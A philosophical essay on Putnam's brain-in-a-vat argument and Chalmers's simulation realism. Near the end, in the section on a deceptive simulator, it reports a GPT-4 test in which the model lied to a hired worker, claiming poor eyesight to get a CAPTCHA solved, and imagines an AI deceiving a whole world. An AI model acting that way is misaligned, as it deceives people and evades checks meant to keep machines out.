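Most replies to scepticism allow that a person might be simulated, or a brain in a vat, and ask whether she can know that she isn't. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued instead that "I am a brain in a vat" refutes itself, because someone who had always been one could not truly say so. If "I am simulated" refutes itself in the same way, the simulation hypothesis faces a serious objection that doesn't depend on evidence or on the number of simulated people.

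### Words and contact

The book's first chapter, Putnam's *Brains in a vat*, begins with an ant crawling over sand and leaving a track that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would agree that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not mean to draw anything.

Putnam thinks that words and mental images, like the track, do not stand for anything through resemblance alone. A person can refer to trees only if she has had some causal contact with trees, or with things in terms of which she can describe them. The contact can be indirect. Ruth can talk about volcanoes without having seen one, because she learned the word from people whose use of it goes back to someone who had seen one.

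Putnam's best-known support for this view is a story about Twin Earth, a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. As Thorpe and Wright note in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, most people judge that when an Earth speaker's double there says "water", she refers to the other liquid, although everything seems the same to her as to the speaker on Earth. If they are right, what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, a view called semantic externalism.

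### The argument and Brueckner's objection

In Putnam's scenario, everybody has always been a brain in a vat, and the machinery that stimulates the brains came about by chance, so there are no scientists from whom the brains could have picked up words. The brains have had no contact with trees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, Anthony Brueckner suggests that a brain's word "tree" most plausibly refers to the feature of the program that regularly causes its experiences of trees, since that feature does for the brain what trees do for us. "Brain" and "vat" refer to program features too. Putnam's reasoning then goes like this:

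1. Either I have always been a brain in a vat, or I have not.
2. If I have, my word "brain" refers to one feature of the program and my word "vat" to another.
3. My sentence "I have always been a brain in a vat" is then true only if I have always been the first feature, located in the second.
4. I have not, because I am a piece of living tissue. So the sentence is false.
5. If I have not always been a brain in a vat, my words have their ordinary meanings, and the sentence is false.
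6. So the sentence is false either way.

Brueckner objected in 1986 that this conclusion is about a sentence, whereas Ruth wanted to learn something about herself. To get from one to the other, she needs the further premise that her sentence "I have not always been a brain in a vat" is true if and only if she has not always been a brain in a vat. This premise, an instance of what philosophers call disquotation, is correct if Ruth speaks ordinary English. If she is in the vat, the sentence is instead true if and only if she is not a certain program feature. So it seems she must know she is outside the vat before she may use the premise.

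### Button's defence

The philosopher Tim Button, in *Brains in vats and model theory*, defends a shorter version that does not mention truth:

1. When a lifelong brain in a vat uses the word "brain", it is not talking about brains.
2. When I use the word, I am talking about brains.
3. So I have not spent my whole life as a brain in a vat.

A sceptic who rejects the first premise has to say that the word "brain" refers to brains even though nobody in that world has ever had any contact with one. Button calls this a magical theory of reference because it treats the letters themselves as tied to brains. The sceptic can accept such a theory, but then her challenge no longer starts from things we already accept, as it was supposed to.

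If the sceptic rejects the second premise, she admits that "brain" in her own warning, "you might be a brain in a vat", does not refer to brains, so she has failed to describe the danger. She could say that the word refers to brains only during philosophical discussions, but Button answers that this relies on the same magical account of reference, limited to those discussions.

Brueckner's encyclopedia entry offers a similar reply to his own objection. Ruth does not need to know whether she speaks English or the language of the vat, only that "brain" in her language refers to brains if it refers to anything. This is as safe as "I am here", which anybody can say truly anywhere. But saying "I am here" does not help a woman locked in a moving van find out where she is.

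Thorpe and Wright think Putnam's argument answers a sceptic who describes the vat and asks Ruth to worry about it, because if Ruth understands the description she is not in the vat. They are less sure that it would give an undecided person a reason to believe its conclusion. They compare this person to a zoologist, possibly hallucinating from malaria, who sees what looks like a jaguar on a sandbank and thinks "that cat is magnificent". Some philosophers hold that one can have such a thought only if there is a cat for it to be about. The zoologist still can't use this theory to prove that she isn't hallucinating, because if she doubts the cat she should also doubt that she has had a thought of that kind. Thorpe and Wright give the Scottish verdict "not proven" on whether Putnam's argument has the same fault.

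### What "computer" refers to

Putnam's argument needs changing for a simulated person, because her brain is part of the program. If Ruth has been simulated all her life, her word "tree" refers to simulated trees and her word "brain" to simulated brains, so "I have a brain" is true when she says it. If she says "I am simulated", meaning that her mind is part of a program running on a computer, whether that is true depends on what her word "computer" refers to.

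If "computer" works like "water", it refers to things of the same underlying kind as the laptops Ruth has used. Those laptops are patterns within the program. The machine running the program is not such a pattern, so Ruth's sentence "I am simulated" is false, even though she is simulated.

If a computer is anything that carries out computations, whatever it is made of, then the machine in base reality is a computer, and a simulated person who says "I am simulated" is right. David Chalmers takes this view. He accepts that Putnam's argument may work for "brain", which names a natural kind, but denies that it works for general terms such as "envatted", his word for being in a simulation. He therefore calls the argument a red herring.

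Alternatively, Ruth's use of the word may not settle the matter. People in 1850 used "letter" only for messages on paper, and their usage does not determine whether an email is a letter. The sentence "I am simulated" would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false until somebody decided how far to extend the word.

Chalmers's reading best fits how people use "computer". They have applied the word to machines made of gears, valves and silicon chips, and to clerks who did sums, without looking for a shared material. Ruth has also had contact with real examples of computing, because a simulated laptop does compute, even though a simulated tree contains no sap.

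Olaf Mueller (2001), in *Does Putnam's Argument Beg the Question against the Skeptic?*, reaches the opposite result for a brain in a vat. He points out that Putnam's argument fails if it uses the word "tiger", because it then assumes that there are tigers, which the sceptic doubts. He therefore uses "computer" instead, since the sceptic's own scenario includes a computer. Mueller holds that a speaker can refer to computers only after appropriate contact with one, and that the brain has had none. Although the brain is wired to a computer, that machine causes it to say "cup" and "tree" as much as "computer", so the wiring does not connect the machine to the word "computer" in particular.

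This is persuasive if the program only produces the appearance of a laptop. It is much less persuasive if the program also carries out the laptop's calculations, because the brain has then used something that computes. Bostrom thinks simulators would have to carry out such calculations for people who check their computers' results.

### A simulation in Ruth's laboratory

Suppose that Ruth works in a laboratory where a machine runs a simulation containing conscious people, one of whom is called Omar. The staff say that Omar is simulated and that visitors are not, so the word "simulated" has an everyday use. Ruth and her colleagues do not know that they are themselves part of a program running on a machine in base reality. If Ruth says "I am simulated", is her statement true?

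If "simulated" stands for the relation between Omar and the machine in the corner, Ruth can truly say "I am simulated", because she has that relation to the machine in base reality. She learned the word through a contrast between Omar and people like herself, but this need not make her sentence false. People once used "star" for the points of light in the night sky, as opposed to the Sun, and then found out that the Sun is a star. They had a false belief about the Sun, and the word did not have to change its meaning.

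If "computer" refers only to the kind of machine found in the speaker's own world, Omar can use a version of Putnam's reasoning to prove that his sentence "I am simulated" is false. His reasoning is correct even though Ruth can switch him off, because his word "computer" doesn't refer to the machine he runs on.

Ruth can also describe her predicament without using the disputed words, by saying "perhaps I stand to something as Omar stands to that machine". Thorpe and Wright reject the worry that Ruth does not know what she has proved, arguing that she cannot describe the possibility she has supposedly failed to exclude. But with Omar as a model, she can describe it in outline. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the general point in a 1986 reply to Putnam: "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am".

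The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives an answer from Gary Ebbs. Someone who learns Danish may gain thoughts she could not have had before, but Danes share her space and deal with the same things. Ebbs argues that anyone who takes causal contact seriously cannot make sense of thoughts about objects that have no place in our space and time. Yet Ruth's thoughts about her kitchen are exactly that kind of thought for Omar, who could travel forever in his world without reaching it. Ebbs can reply that Ruth understands this only because she sees both sides, and that she cannot see both sides of her own case. That is true, but people often extend a relation beyond the examples they have seen. Someone who knows that her mother had a mother can wonder about the first woman's ancestors without having met any of them.

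Ruth could also give Omar the missing contact by sending him a message. Once a window in his world displays words she typed, he can refer to whoever sent them, just as she can refer to volcanoes through other speakers. Lim tries to extend Putnam's argument to simulations in *Why we are not living in the computer simulation*, and defines the kind he wants to rule out as one without such communication.

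The makers of an ancestor simulation copy the speech of people who had real trees, so Ruth's word "tree" has a history that goes back to real trees. Putnam's vat arose by chance, which rules out such a history. But a word's history does not always determine what it refers to now. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland, and it now refers to the island because people came to use it that way. Ruth and everyone she knows use "tree" for simulated trees, so the word probably refers to those.

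Lim replies to Chalmers that the argument does not need the word "simulation". If a simulated person's word "brain" does not refer to brains and Ruth's does, she is not simulated. The first premise is true of Omar, whose word refers to the brains in his world and not to those in Ruth's, but Ruth can conclude only that she does not live in Omar's simulation. If she lives in another one, what she calls brains are parts of a program, and the simulated people around her refer to them too. Chalmers makes a similar point about the film The Matrix. Ruth cannot be in the Matrix itself, since that is a particular system in a story told in her world, but she could still be in another system of the same kind.

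Brueckner considers the related worry that trees might turn out to be program features, much as Putnam suggested that cats might turn out to be robots. A brain in a vat would then refer to trees after all. Brueckner answers that a sceptic who says this undermines her own argument, because being in a vat would no longer make "there is a tree" false. This reply defends our beliefs about trees but leaves open whether we are simulated.

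### Somebody simulated since yesterday

Putnam's argument applies only to people who have been in a vat or a simulation for a long time. If somebody moved Ruth into a simulation last night, her words still refer to the trees and computers she grew up with, and "I am in a simulation" is true on every reading. Brueckner and Button both accept this limit. Her words might gradually come to refer to simulated things, but Lim points out that there is no definite moment at which this happens.

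Thorpe and Wright think she can deal with this possibility in another way. If she was outside until last night, her beliefs about last week are sound, including her belief that nobody could put her in a vat. They then describe a harder case, in which somebody put her in the vat a few years ago and she acquired all her beliefs about the available technology afterwards. Dainton's traveller, who spends a day in 2002 with false memories laid over her own, is in much the same position. Since the traveller learned her words in base reality, Putnam's argument cannot show that she is not on such a trip, and it does not affect Dainton's count of simulated days.

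### Words that reach further

Ruth could avoid the word "computer" and say that somebody created her world, or that something outside it causes what happens in it. Putnam objected to this kind of reply in 1994. Thorpe and Wright report that he pressed for a fuller description of the supposed situation and argued that a brain in a vat could not use words such as "cause", "law" and "space" to describe it either.

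His reply works best for "space". The simulators are at no distance from Ruth in any direction she can point, so she cannot mean "outside" in the ordinary sense when she says they are outside. It works badly for "cause". When one simulated ball hits another, the stored state of the first changes the stored state of the second, so Ruth has observed real causes, just as she has used things that really compute. She can also say that she was "created by someone" without having met the creator. She can refer to the person who built an old wall as its builder, and Putnam's condition allows for such descriptions. Chalmers adds that "friend" and "action" do not change their reference between worlds as easily as "Tucson" or "hair" does.

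The word "real" is less useful to a simulated person. People call flowers real as opposed to silk, and banknotes real as opposed to forged, so "my world is not real" means little until she specifies the contrast. But she can say, without that word, that somebody who is nowhere in the space she perceives set up the process that produces everything in it. Many religious believers have said something similar without having any contact with the creator that they could point to.

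### Whether the hypothesis is inconsistent

None of this makes the simulation hypothesis inconsistent. Thorpe and Wright point out that even if Putnam's argument succeeds completely, it shows that we are not lifelong brains in vats but does not rule out that we could have been. A world in which people have always lived that way is possible, and its inhabitants would lack our word for their condition. *Putnam's Argument that the Claim that We are Brains-in-a-vat is Self-Refuting* similarly concludes that his reasoning establishes only what such a brain cannot assert.

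Some ways of stating the simulation hypothesis do fail, such as "I am in the Matrix" and, as Lim points out, "our descendants are simulating us". The simulators of Ruth's world cannot be her descendants, because any children she has are in the simulation with her. Bostrom's hypothesis requires only that the simulators descend from people like us.

The argument about words also does not affect Bostrom's numbers. Suppose that "simulated" does have the narrow meaning, so that everybody who says "I am not simulated" speaks truly in her own language. The sentence is then true for a billion people in Omar's position and for everyone in base reality, so its truth is no evidence about which group Ruth is in. If she gave a 25% credence to being related to some machine as Omar is related to hers, she should still give it 25% after working through Putnam's proof.

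## Whether life in a simulation would be an illusion

The sceptical argument about hands assumes that a simulated person has no hands. Most people find this obvious, as Chalmers once did, and the DVD case of *The Matrix* describes the film's world as a hoax. Chalmers now defends simulation realism, the view that Ruth's cup and hands would be real even if she had been simulated all her life. He can therefore accept that Ruth might be simulated, and that she could never find out, without accepting that she might have no cup.

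### A table made of bits

In "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003), David Chalmers splits the simulation hypothesis into three claims and asks whether any of them would make "there is a table" false.

Suppose first that physicists found that quarks and electrons are made of bits, which change step by step according to an algorithm. They would have learned something surprising about tables, as they did when they found that tables are mostly empty space, but nobody concluded from that that there were no tables. The bits might in turn consist of something more basic, as the bits in a laptop consist of voltages.

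Suppose next that beings outside our space and time created everything in it. Many religious people believe this and still believe that tables exist. Suppose finally that Ruth's mind lies outside physical space, receives its perceptions from things in that space and sends its decisions back. Descartes believed something close to this and still thought he had a body.

If all three claims are true, and the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, then Ruth's mind exchanges signals with an artificial simulation. That also describes a lifelong brain in a vat. Chalmers concludes that anyone who accepts one description should accept the other. None of the three claims implies that the table doesn't exist, so the simulation hypothesis doesn't imply it either.

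The third claim no longer applies if Ruth's mind is part of the program, because her thinking then depends on the same computation as her cup. Only the claims about creation and computation remain. Chalmers thinks the conclusion still follows, provided that a program can have experiences. He also describes an intermediate case, based on research into artificial life, in which simple rules govern the creatures' surroundings and separate, more complicated rules govern their thinking. Scientists among these creatures would never find the basis of thought in their own heads, and would correctly conclude that their minds lay outside the physical world.

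The argument concerns what Ruth should believe if she is simulated. It does not imply that a virtual cup is a cup from everybody's point of view. If Ruth is not simulated, what Omar drinks from in her laboratory's machine is not a cup in her sense of the word. But if she discovers that she has been simulated all along, she learns that cups, in her sense of the word, are patterns of bits.

One objection is that a brain in a vat thinks it is walking in the sun when it is alone in a dark room. Chalmers replies that the brain is in the dark room but the person need not be. If Descartes was right that his mind was immaterial, an angel inspecting it would find no sunlight falling on it, but would be wrong to infer that he was not out in the sun. Similarly, ordinary people's brains are always in the dark, even when the people themselves are out in the sun.

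A stronger objection is that a simulated storm is not a storm, so a simulated table is not a table. Chalmers does not claim that simulating something always produces it, and relies instead on two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physical space and time, with an element for every particle, could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that if a computation could do this, it does not matter what carries it out or why anyone built it. He adds that the computation must also cause our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with nobody connected to it is only a simulation.

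The argument depends mainly on the first principle. Someone might accept that bits could underlie matter if each bit were located where its particle is, but deny that the same bits could do so if they were scattered through a data centre.

### The argument from structure

Replies to the sceptic usually try to show that Ruth can know she is not simulated. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, attacks the other premise, that if she does not know this, she does not know she has hands. O. K. Bouwsma had already attacked it in 1949, arguing that Descartes's demon deceives nobody, because people call something an illusion only if they could discover it. Avnur's *The Skeptic and the Veridicalist* opens with a similar remark by Leibniz, who would call a dream "real enough" if people who reasoned well were never deceived by it. Chalmers rejects this approach, since he can make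 sense of an illusion that nobody could discover.

Chalmers's own argument starts from the content of physical theories. Physicists describe an electron by what it does, such as how it repels other electrons and how a magnet deflects it. Chalmers thinks there is nothing more to such theories, so an electron is whatever plays the electron role. The philosopher Grace Helton, in *The Simulation Hypothesis, Social Knowledge, and a Meaningful Life*, explains the idea with a mug. A mug must, among other things, be suitable for holding liquid and drinking from, and a liquid is in turn something that behaves in certain ways.

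For Ruth's cup, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A cup is whatever plays the role of a cup. It holds tea, rests on tables, breaks when it falls, and causes people to see and feel a cup.
2. If Ruth is in a detailed lifelong simulation, something in the computer plays that role. The stored state of the cup changes the stored states of the tea and the table, and it causes her experiences.
3. So if she is in such a simulation, there is a cup.

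The second step requires real causal links within the machine. Putnam and Searle both argued that almost any object can be interpreted as running almost any program, because the changing states of a wall or a rock can be matched to the steps of a computation. If such a match were enough, every rock would contain Ruth's kitchen. Chalmers also requires the parts of the machine to affect one another as the program specifies, including in situations that never arise. For example, the cup's stored position would have changed if Ruth had pushed it. A rock whose states are merely matched to the program afterwards does not meet this condition.

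It may be impossible to say exactly which bits make up a simulated cup. Chalmers replies that physicists cannot say exactly which part of the quantum wavefunction is a chair, but chairs still exist.

If the argument succeeds, Ruth's ignorance of whether she is simulated no longer threatens her knowledge of the cup. Similarly, she may not know whether the cup came from Staffordshire or Jingdezhen, but it is a cup in either case. Chalmers still maintains that she cannot know she is unsimulated. His 2003 paper argues that a simulated person's beliefs would be true, but only expresses an inclination to say that they would be knowledge.

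Ruth may not be sure that simulation realism is correct. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated and a 50% chance that simulation realism is true. Her credence that there is a cup should then be 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%, which still leaves a large doubt by everyday standards. Chalmers could reply that people do not usually let metaphysics affect their everyday confidence in this way. Some philosophers hold that only particles exist and that no particles ever make up a table. A student who finds this half convincing does not become any less confident, in everyday life, that there is a table in her flat.

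### Whether simulated space is space

Terry Horgan, Christopher Peacocke and Helton each published a commentary on *Reality+* in 2024, and Chalmers replied to all three. Horgan thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, such as being round or being to the left of something. A brain in a vat has the same experiences as Ruth and attributes the same properties to things around it, but nothing it is connected to has those properties, so on his view its beliefs are mostly false.

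Chalmers replies with a comparison to colour. An apple looks as if a simple, primitive redness covers its skin, as one might have in the Garden of Eden. Apples have no such quality, yet they are red, because "red" applies to whatever property normally makes things look that way. Space also looks simpler than it is. Things seem to sit in a single absolute container that obeys Euclid's geometry, but according to relativity, an object's length depends on the observer's motion. Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If Ruth is simulated, Chalmers says, her world lacks the space of Eden, but an unsimulated world lacks it too.

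Horgan accepts this treatment of colour but rejects it for space. He holds that our spatial words can refer only to certain properties, and that digital properties are not among them. Chalmers finds the grounds for this restriction unclear.

However, relativity does not fully support Chalmers. It changed the geometry of space, but a cup on a table is still next to the table, whereas in a simulation the numbers that record their positions may be stored in different buildings. A better example, from his 2003 paper, is that physicists take seriously the idea that space arises from something that is not spatial. If they confirmed it, they would say that they had found out what space is, not that distances do not exist.

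One might still worry that distances obey laws that could not have been otherwise, whereas the stored numbers obey them only because the programmers wrote the program that way. For example, walking from the table to the door by way of the sink cannot be shorter than walking straight there. Chalmers could answer that obeying this rule is part of the role distances play, so numbers that broke it would not count as distances.

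Peacocke objects that something could play the role of space without being space. Chalmers picks out space partly by motion, since things change position continuously, partly by interaction, since nearby things affect each other more, and partly by the experiences of distance that it causes. Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds in which each sound affects only those close to it in pitch, and a sound can glide up or down. Pitch then satisfies the conditions about motion and interaction, but it is not a third dimension of space. Only the condition about experience could rule pitch out, and Peacocke thinks that condition is circular, because explaining what a spatial experience is requires mentioning space.

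Chalmers asks us to suppose that what we have always experienced as height is really pitch, so that lifting a cup onto a high shelf raises its pitch. He thinks we would then say that height had turned out to be pitch. This account of space relies on spatial experience, so it would be circular to define spatial experience in terms of space. Chalmers instead defines it in terms of the simple space of Eden, an imagined world that is exactly as it appears. He adds that we can recognise a spatial experience before we know what space is. He concedes that the matter is less clear if pitch plays no part in perception. Simulated space therefore seems to count as space partly because people experience it as space.

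Peacocke also uses a view of evidence like Williamson's to argue that we can know we are unsimulated. Ruth's evidence includes the cube she sees, which rules out a simulation if philosophy can establish that simulated worlds contain no cubes. Chalmers replies with a case in which a reliable authority tells Ruth that half the world's population, chosen at random, has just swallowed a drug that makes people hallucinate normal surroundings. Ruth then sees a cat. Even if she has not taken the drug, she should be only 50% confident that the cat is there. Similarly, if she knows that nine worlds in ten contain only simulated tables, seeing a table should make her at most 10% confident that it is unsimulated.

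He mentions the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that people in such cases may still have their knowledge. Even on her view, it would be unreasonable for Ruth to keep believing in the cat.

### Virtual objects as fictions

Many people would say that a dragon in a computer game is a fiction. Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman defended this view in 2019, using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Children in a wood may agree that every tree stump is a bear. The stumps are real props, and in the game there is a bear wherever there is a stump, but there are no real bears. On this view, the computer's data and the images on the screen are also props.

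The view has an advantage over the claim that a virtual dragon is a piece of data. Knowles points out that virtual reality has a "messy relationship" to digital reality and can be inconsistent. In an invented example, a character is dead according to a game's story but stands in the market selling bread. The data are in one definite state, so the contradiction must be in something else.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a similar judgement about whole worlds. He holds that neither the Matrix nor the holodeck of *Star Trek* is a real world, and that making them more convincing would not change this. Chalmers agrees that how convincing a world is does not determine whether it is real, since his argument depends on causes, not appearances.

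A player has cups at home and treats the one on the screen as a cup only for the purposes of the game. If Ruth has always been simulated, she is not pretending, and she has no other cups to compare hers with. One could therefore hold that the dragon in the game is fictional but Ruth's cup is real.

Even in games, some of what happens is real. The philosopher David Velleman observes in LibreTexts' *Virtual Selves* that somebody who saw the virtual world Second Life without knowing how it worked would think she was watching a cartoon about invented people. Once she learned that users controlled the figures, she would attribute the conversations and purchases to real people.

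### Simulations that leave things out

Chalmers's first principle requires a simulation to have an element for every particle, but Bostrom expects simulators to leave most particles out to save computation. In a separate argument for such simulations, Chalmers says there could have been a world in which tables were basic objects with a shape, a position and a colour, and no atoms inside them. Its inhabitants would be right about tables and wrong about atoms. He says the same of people in a simulation that tracks only large objects.

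The *Online Appendices for Reality+* show how this affects science. If a bowl of ice melts while nobody is looking, the simulators can just calculate the water's temperature a day later. If somebody watches, the simulators need a model of the melting, and if she films it for later analysis, they need a much better one. Where they take a shortcut, the process that scientists infer never took place. Chalmers accepts that the simulation argument can easily become an argument for doubting some kinds of scientific knowledge.

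Other simulations leave out places and people. Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) describes one that contains a single city. Everybody in the city exists, and it may be a century old, but its edge is only a false screen. Residents who travel beyond it vanish and later reappear with false memories of their trip. A smaller simulation might contain a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk, or one person waking from a nap in a dark room. Another might have begun on 1 April 2024 with its old buildings and fossils in place. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "epistemically catastrophic" because so many everyday beliefs would be false.

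In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that a complete world is simpler to simulate than part of one, because simulators need only specify a few laws and let the world run. Schwitzgebel replies that a planet has simpler laws than a city but more objects, people and events. Chalmers also allows that simulators might leave out everything beyond the solar system to save money, and Schwitzgebel thinks they could leave out everything beyond the city for the same reason.

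Chalmers answers by asking where detailed memories of absent people would come from. Suppose he remembers a long video call from New York with Schwitzgebel in California, but only New York exists. Something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Chalmers thinks the flaws in a crude model would soon show, so it would take something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel would have talked about his own friends, who also talk by video to other New Yorkers, and the simulators would soon have to simulate billions of people. Chalmers considers whether they could use advanced language models instead, but he regards these as high-grade simulations of a kind.

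His answer works better against a simulated city that must run for years than against a single room simulated for an afternoon. Ruth's memories of her sister may have required a simulation of her sister, but only once. Simulators who had run one complete Earth could copy Ruth from it, memories included, into as many rooms as they liked. Her sister would have existed, though not in the copied Ruth's world, and there might be no sister now for the copy to telephone. In that case the argument from memory shows that there is at least one large simulation, but not how many small ones there are for each large one.

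Chalmers also argues that Ruth, if she is simulated, is unlikely to be in a small simulation. Suppose there are a million simulations of a single person for every large one, and each large one contains a billion people. People in large simulations then outnumber those in small ones by a thousand to one, so the chance that Ruth is in a small one is about one in a thousand. Schwitzgebel accepts that such numbers matter but thinks the computing resources needed for large simulations may matter more. He notes that when we simulate the whole planet, as in climate models, we do not model people individually. Chalmers replies that he already allowed for the difference in resources when he supposed that small simulations were a million times as common.

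Whether a million is enough depends on how simulators divide their computing resources. If one counts only the computation needed for brains, simulating one person takes a billionth as much as simulating a billion people for the same length of time. A million small simulations would then take a thousandth as much as one large one. If simulators divided their resources equally between the two kinds, there would be a billion small simulations for every large one, and half of all simulated people would be alone.

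Short simulations complicate the count further. Eighty years contain about 8.4 million five-minute periods, so if equal computing resources went to five-minute and eighty-year simulations, there would be about 8.4 million short-lived people for every long-lived one. But the short-lived people would experience only half of all the minutes lived. Ruth's credence therefore depends on whether she should think of herself as one person among all people, or of this moment as one among all moments.

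Chalmers doubts that simulators would have much reason to make tiny simulations, and he thinks that if we are simulated, the simulation is probably large. He is tentative about this and allows at least a one-in-ten chance that it is small. Schwitzgebel mentions 10%, 50% and 90% as possible figures without choosing one. He thinks anyone who claims to know nothing about the simulators should also be doubtful, because ignorance cannot justify confidence that our world is large.

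### Other people

Even a simulation of the whole Earth might leave out other people's experiences. The argument from structure can show that the cup is real because a cup is whatever plays a certain role. Chalmers does not think that consciousness consists in playing a role, so the same argument cannot show that Ruth's sister has feelings. Stoljar argues in *Chalmers v Chalmers* that these views are inconsistent. Chalmers denies any general conflict, but grants an apparent tension between his account of space and time and his account of the mind.

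Helton thinks simulators might have good reasons to omit other minds. They might think it wrong to create eight billion people, many of whom would foreseeably have horrible lives, or find that it would take too many resources. They could instead create a few conscious people and fill the rest of the world with convincing automata. Summers and Arvan had raised a similar doubt about the people around a brain in a vat, but Helton's version also applies to simulated people.

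Chalmers replies by counting people again. Suppose there is one simulation with a billion conscious people, and a million others with one conscious person each and 999,999,999 automata. Most of these simulations have only one conscious person, but only about one conscious person in a thousand lives in one of them. He also doubts that a program could copy a human brain in enough detail without having experiences, though he can't rule it out. He thinks it is harder to rule out a program that behaves like a person but has no experiences. His numbers depend on the same guess about how often simulators make worlds with few conscious people, and simulators with moral scruples might make only such worlds.

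Helton's main claim is that this gap matters much more than any doubt about cups. She imagines learning from God that she knows nothing about shrubs and atoms but is right about the minds of her friends. Many people would be shocked and then curious to learn this, but horrified to learn instead that they knew nothing about whether their friends were sentient. She concludes that for many people, knowledge of shrubs and cups adds little or nothing to a life already rich in real relationships.

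Chalmers thinks it matters more that other minds exist than that we know they do. Someone with a lucky, unjustified belief that her sister loves her is far better off than someone whose sister feels nothing. He accepts that a world of automata would be very bad, and that this possibility may give each of us some reason to hope we are not simulated.

### A deceptive simulator

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, accepts that simulated things are real but argues that a simulation could still be a systematic deception. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora who builds a world as unlike her own as possible. Pandora gives it fictional laws, a fake history and an invented religion, and adds AI systems that spread disinformation on its internet.

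Schneider has two reasons for taking seriously the possibility that a deceptive AI runs our world. First, any technological civilisations elsewhere are likely to be far older than ours, by up to billions of years, and she expects the most advanced of them to consist of superintelligent AI, which would be the most likely builder of a simulated world. Second, AI systems already deceive people. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out machines, and told him that it was a person with poor eyesight. Schneider says the probability may not reach 10%, but she does not think we can dismiss it as remote.

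The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it looks. The model lied to get past an obstacle, which suggests that an AI might deceive people who are preventing it from reaching a goal. But Pandora deceives people who exist only because she made them, and Schneider does not say what Pandora would gain from deceiving them.

Chalmers replies that intending to deceive people is not the same as succeeding. If the laws Pandora gives the simulation differ from those of base reality, Ruth does not know the laws of base reality, but her beliefs about how cups fall are about her own world and may be true. He grants that Pandora could deceive Ruth about particular matters by ordinary means, such as forged documents and false reports, but he has no clear idea how she could deceive Ruth about everything. A fake history would still be a serious deception, since it would make most of what Ruth learned at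 school false.

### Tampering with thought

Simulators who altered Ruth's mind directly could leave out even more. In an extreme case they would need no simulated world, because they could play her a film of her life and control her decisions to match it.

Simulation realism does not help here, because it concerns things outside the mind. If someone is tampering with Ruth's reasoning, she cannot trust her reasons for believing in simulation realism either. Chalmers thinks this kind of scepticism is particularly hard to defeat, but he sets it aside as a separate problem and defines the simulation hypothesis to exclude tampering.

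The two problems are distinct by definition, but their probabilities are harder to separate. Chalmers himself notes that code may be easier to manipulate than brains. Bostrom expects simulators to edit people's brains if they notice errors, and Schwitzgebel's city requires its inhabitants to have false memories. The more shortcuts a simulation uses, the more often somebody will have to interfere with the people in it. If Ruth raises her credence that she is in a simulation that uses many shortcuts, she should also raise her credence that someone has altered her memories.

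### What remains in doubt

On Chalmers's view, the different scenarios make different beliefs false:

| Scenario | Beliefs that would be true | Beliefs that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelong simulation of the whole world | Nearly all ordinary beliefs | That nothing lies beneath physics |
| Ruth entered the simulation last night | Where she was born | What is in front of her |
| The simulation began this morning | What is in front of her | Her past |
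| The simulation contains one city or room | What is nearby | Distant places and people |
| Other people are automata | Cups, tables, streets | What other people feel |
| Simulators tamper with her thinking | Whatever they leave alone | Possibly any belief |
| Her experiences have no cause | That she has experiences | All beliefs about things outside her |

In the last scenario, Ruth's experiences are orderly by coincidence. Chalmers calls this the only clear case in which everything we believe about the external world is false. He suggests that if her experiences have any reasonable explanation, then something outside her corresponds to at least some of her beliefs. This assumes only that their order is not a coincidence, and a coincidence on that scale is about as improbable as anything could be.

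He also argues against the partial scenarios on grounds of simplicity. If Ruth moved into a simulation last night, her memories of last week and what she sees today have quite different explanations, and a single explanation for both is simpler. The same goes for a simulation that stops at the edge of the city. But simulators might have a reason to stop there, such as an interest in one city or a limited budget, and the boundary would then be no more arbitrary than the edge of a map.

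Schwitzgebel (2022) wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the simulation hypothesis should shake our confidence about "the past, the future and the existence of Milwaukee". Chalmers's figures give this claim some support. He has a 25% credence that we are simulated and puts the chance that a simulation would be small at one in ten. These figures imply a 2.5% credence that we are in a small simulation, which is more than the 1% or so that Schwitzgebel gives to all radically sceptical scenarios together. Someone who accepts them and lives far from Milwaukee should be slightly less sure that it exists than that there is a cup on their table, because the cup would be real in most small simulations too.
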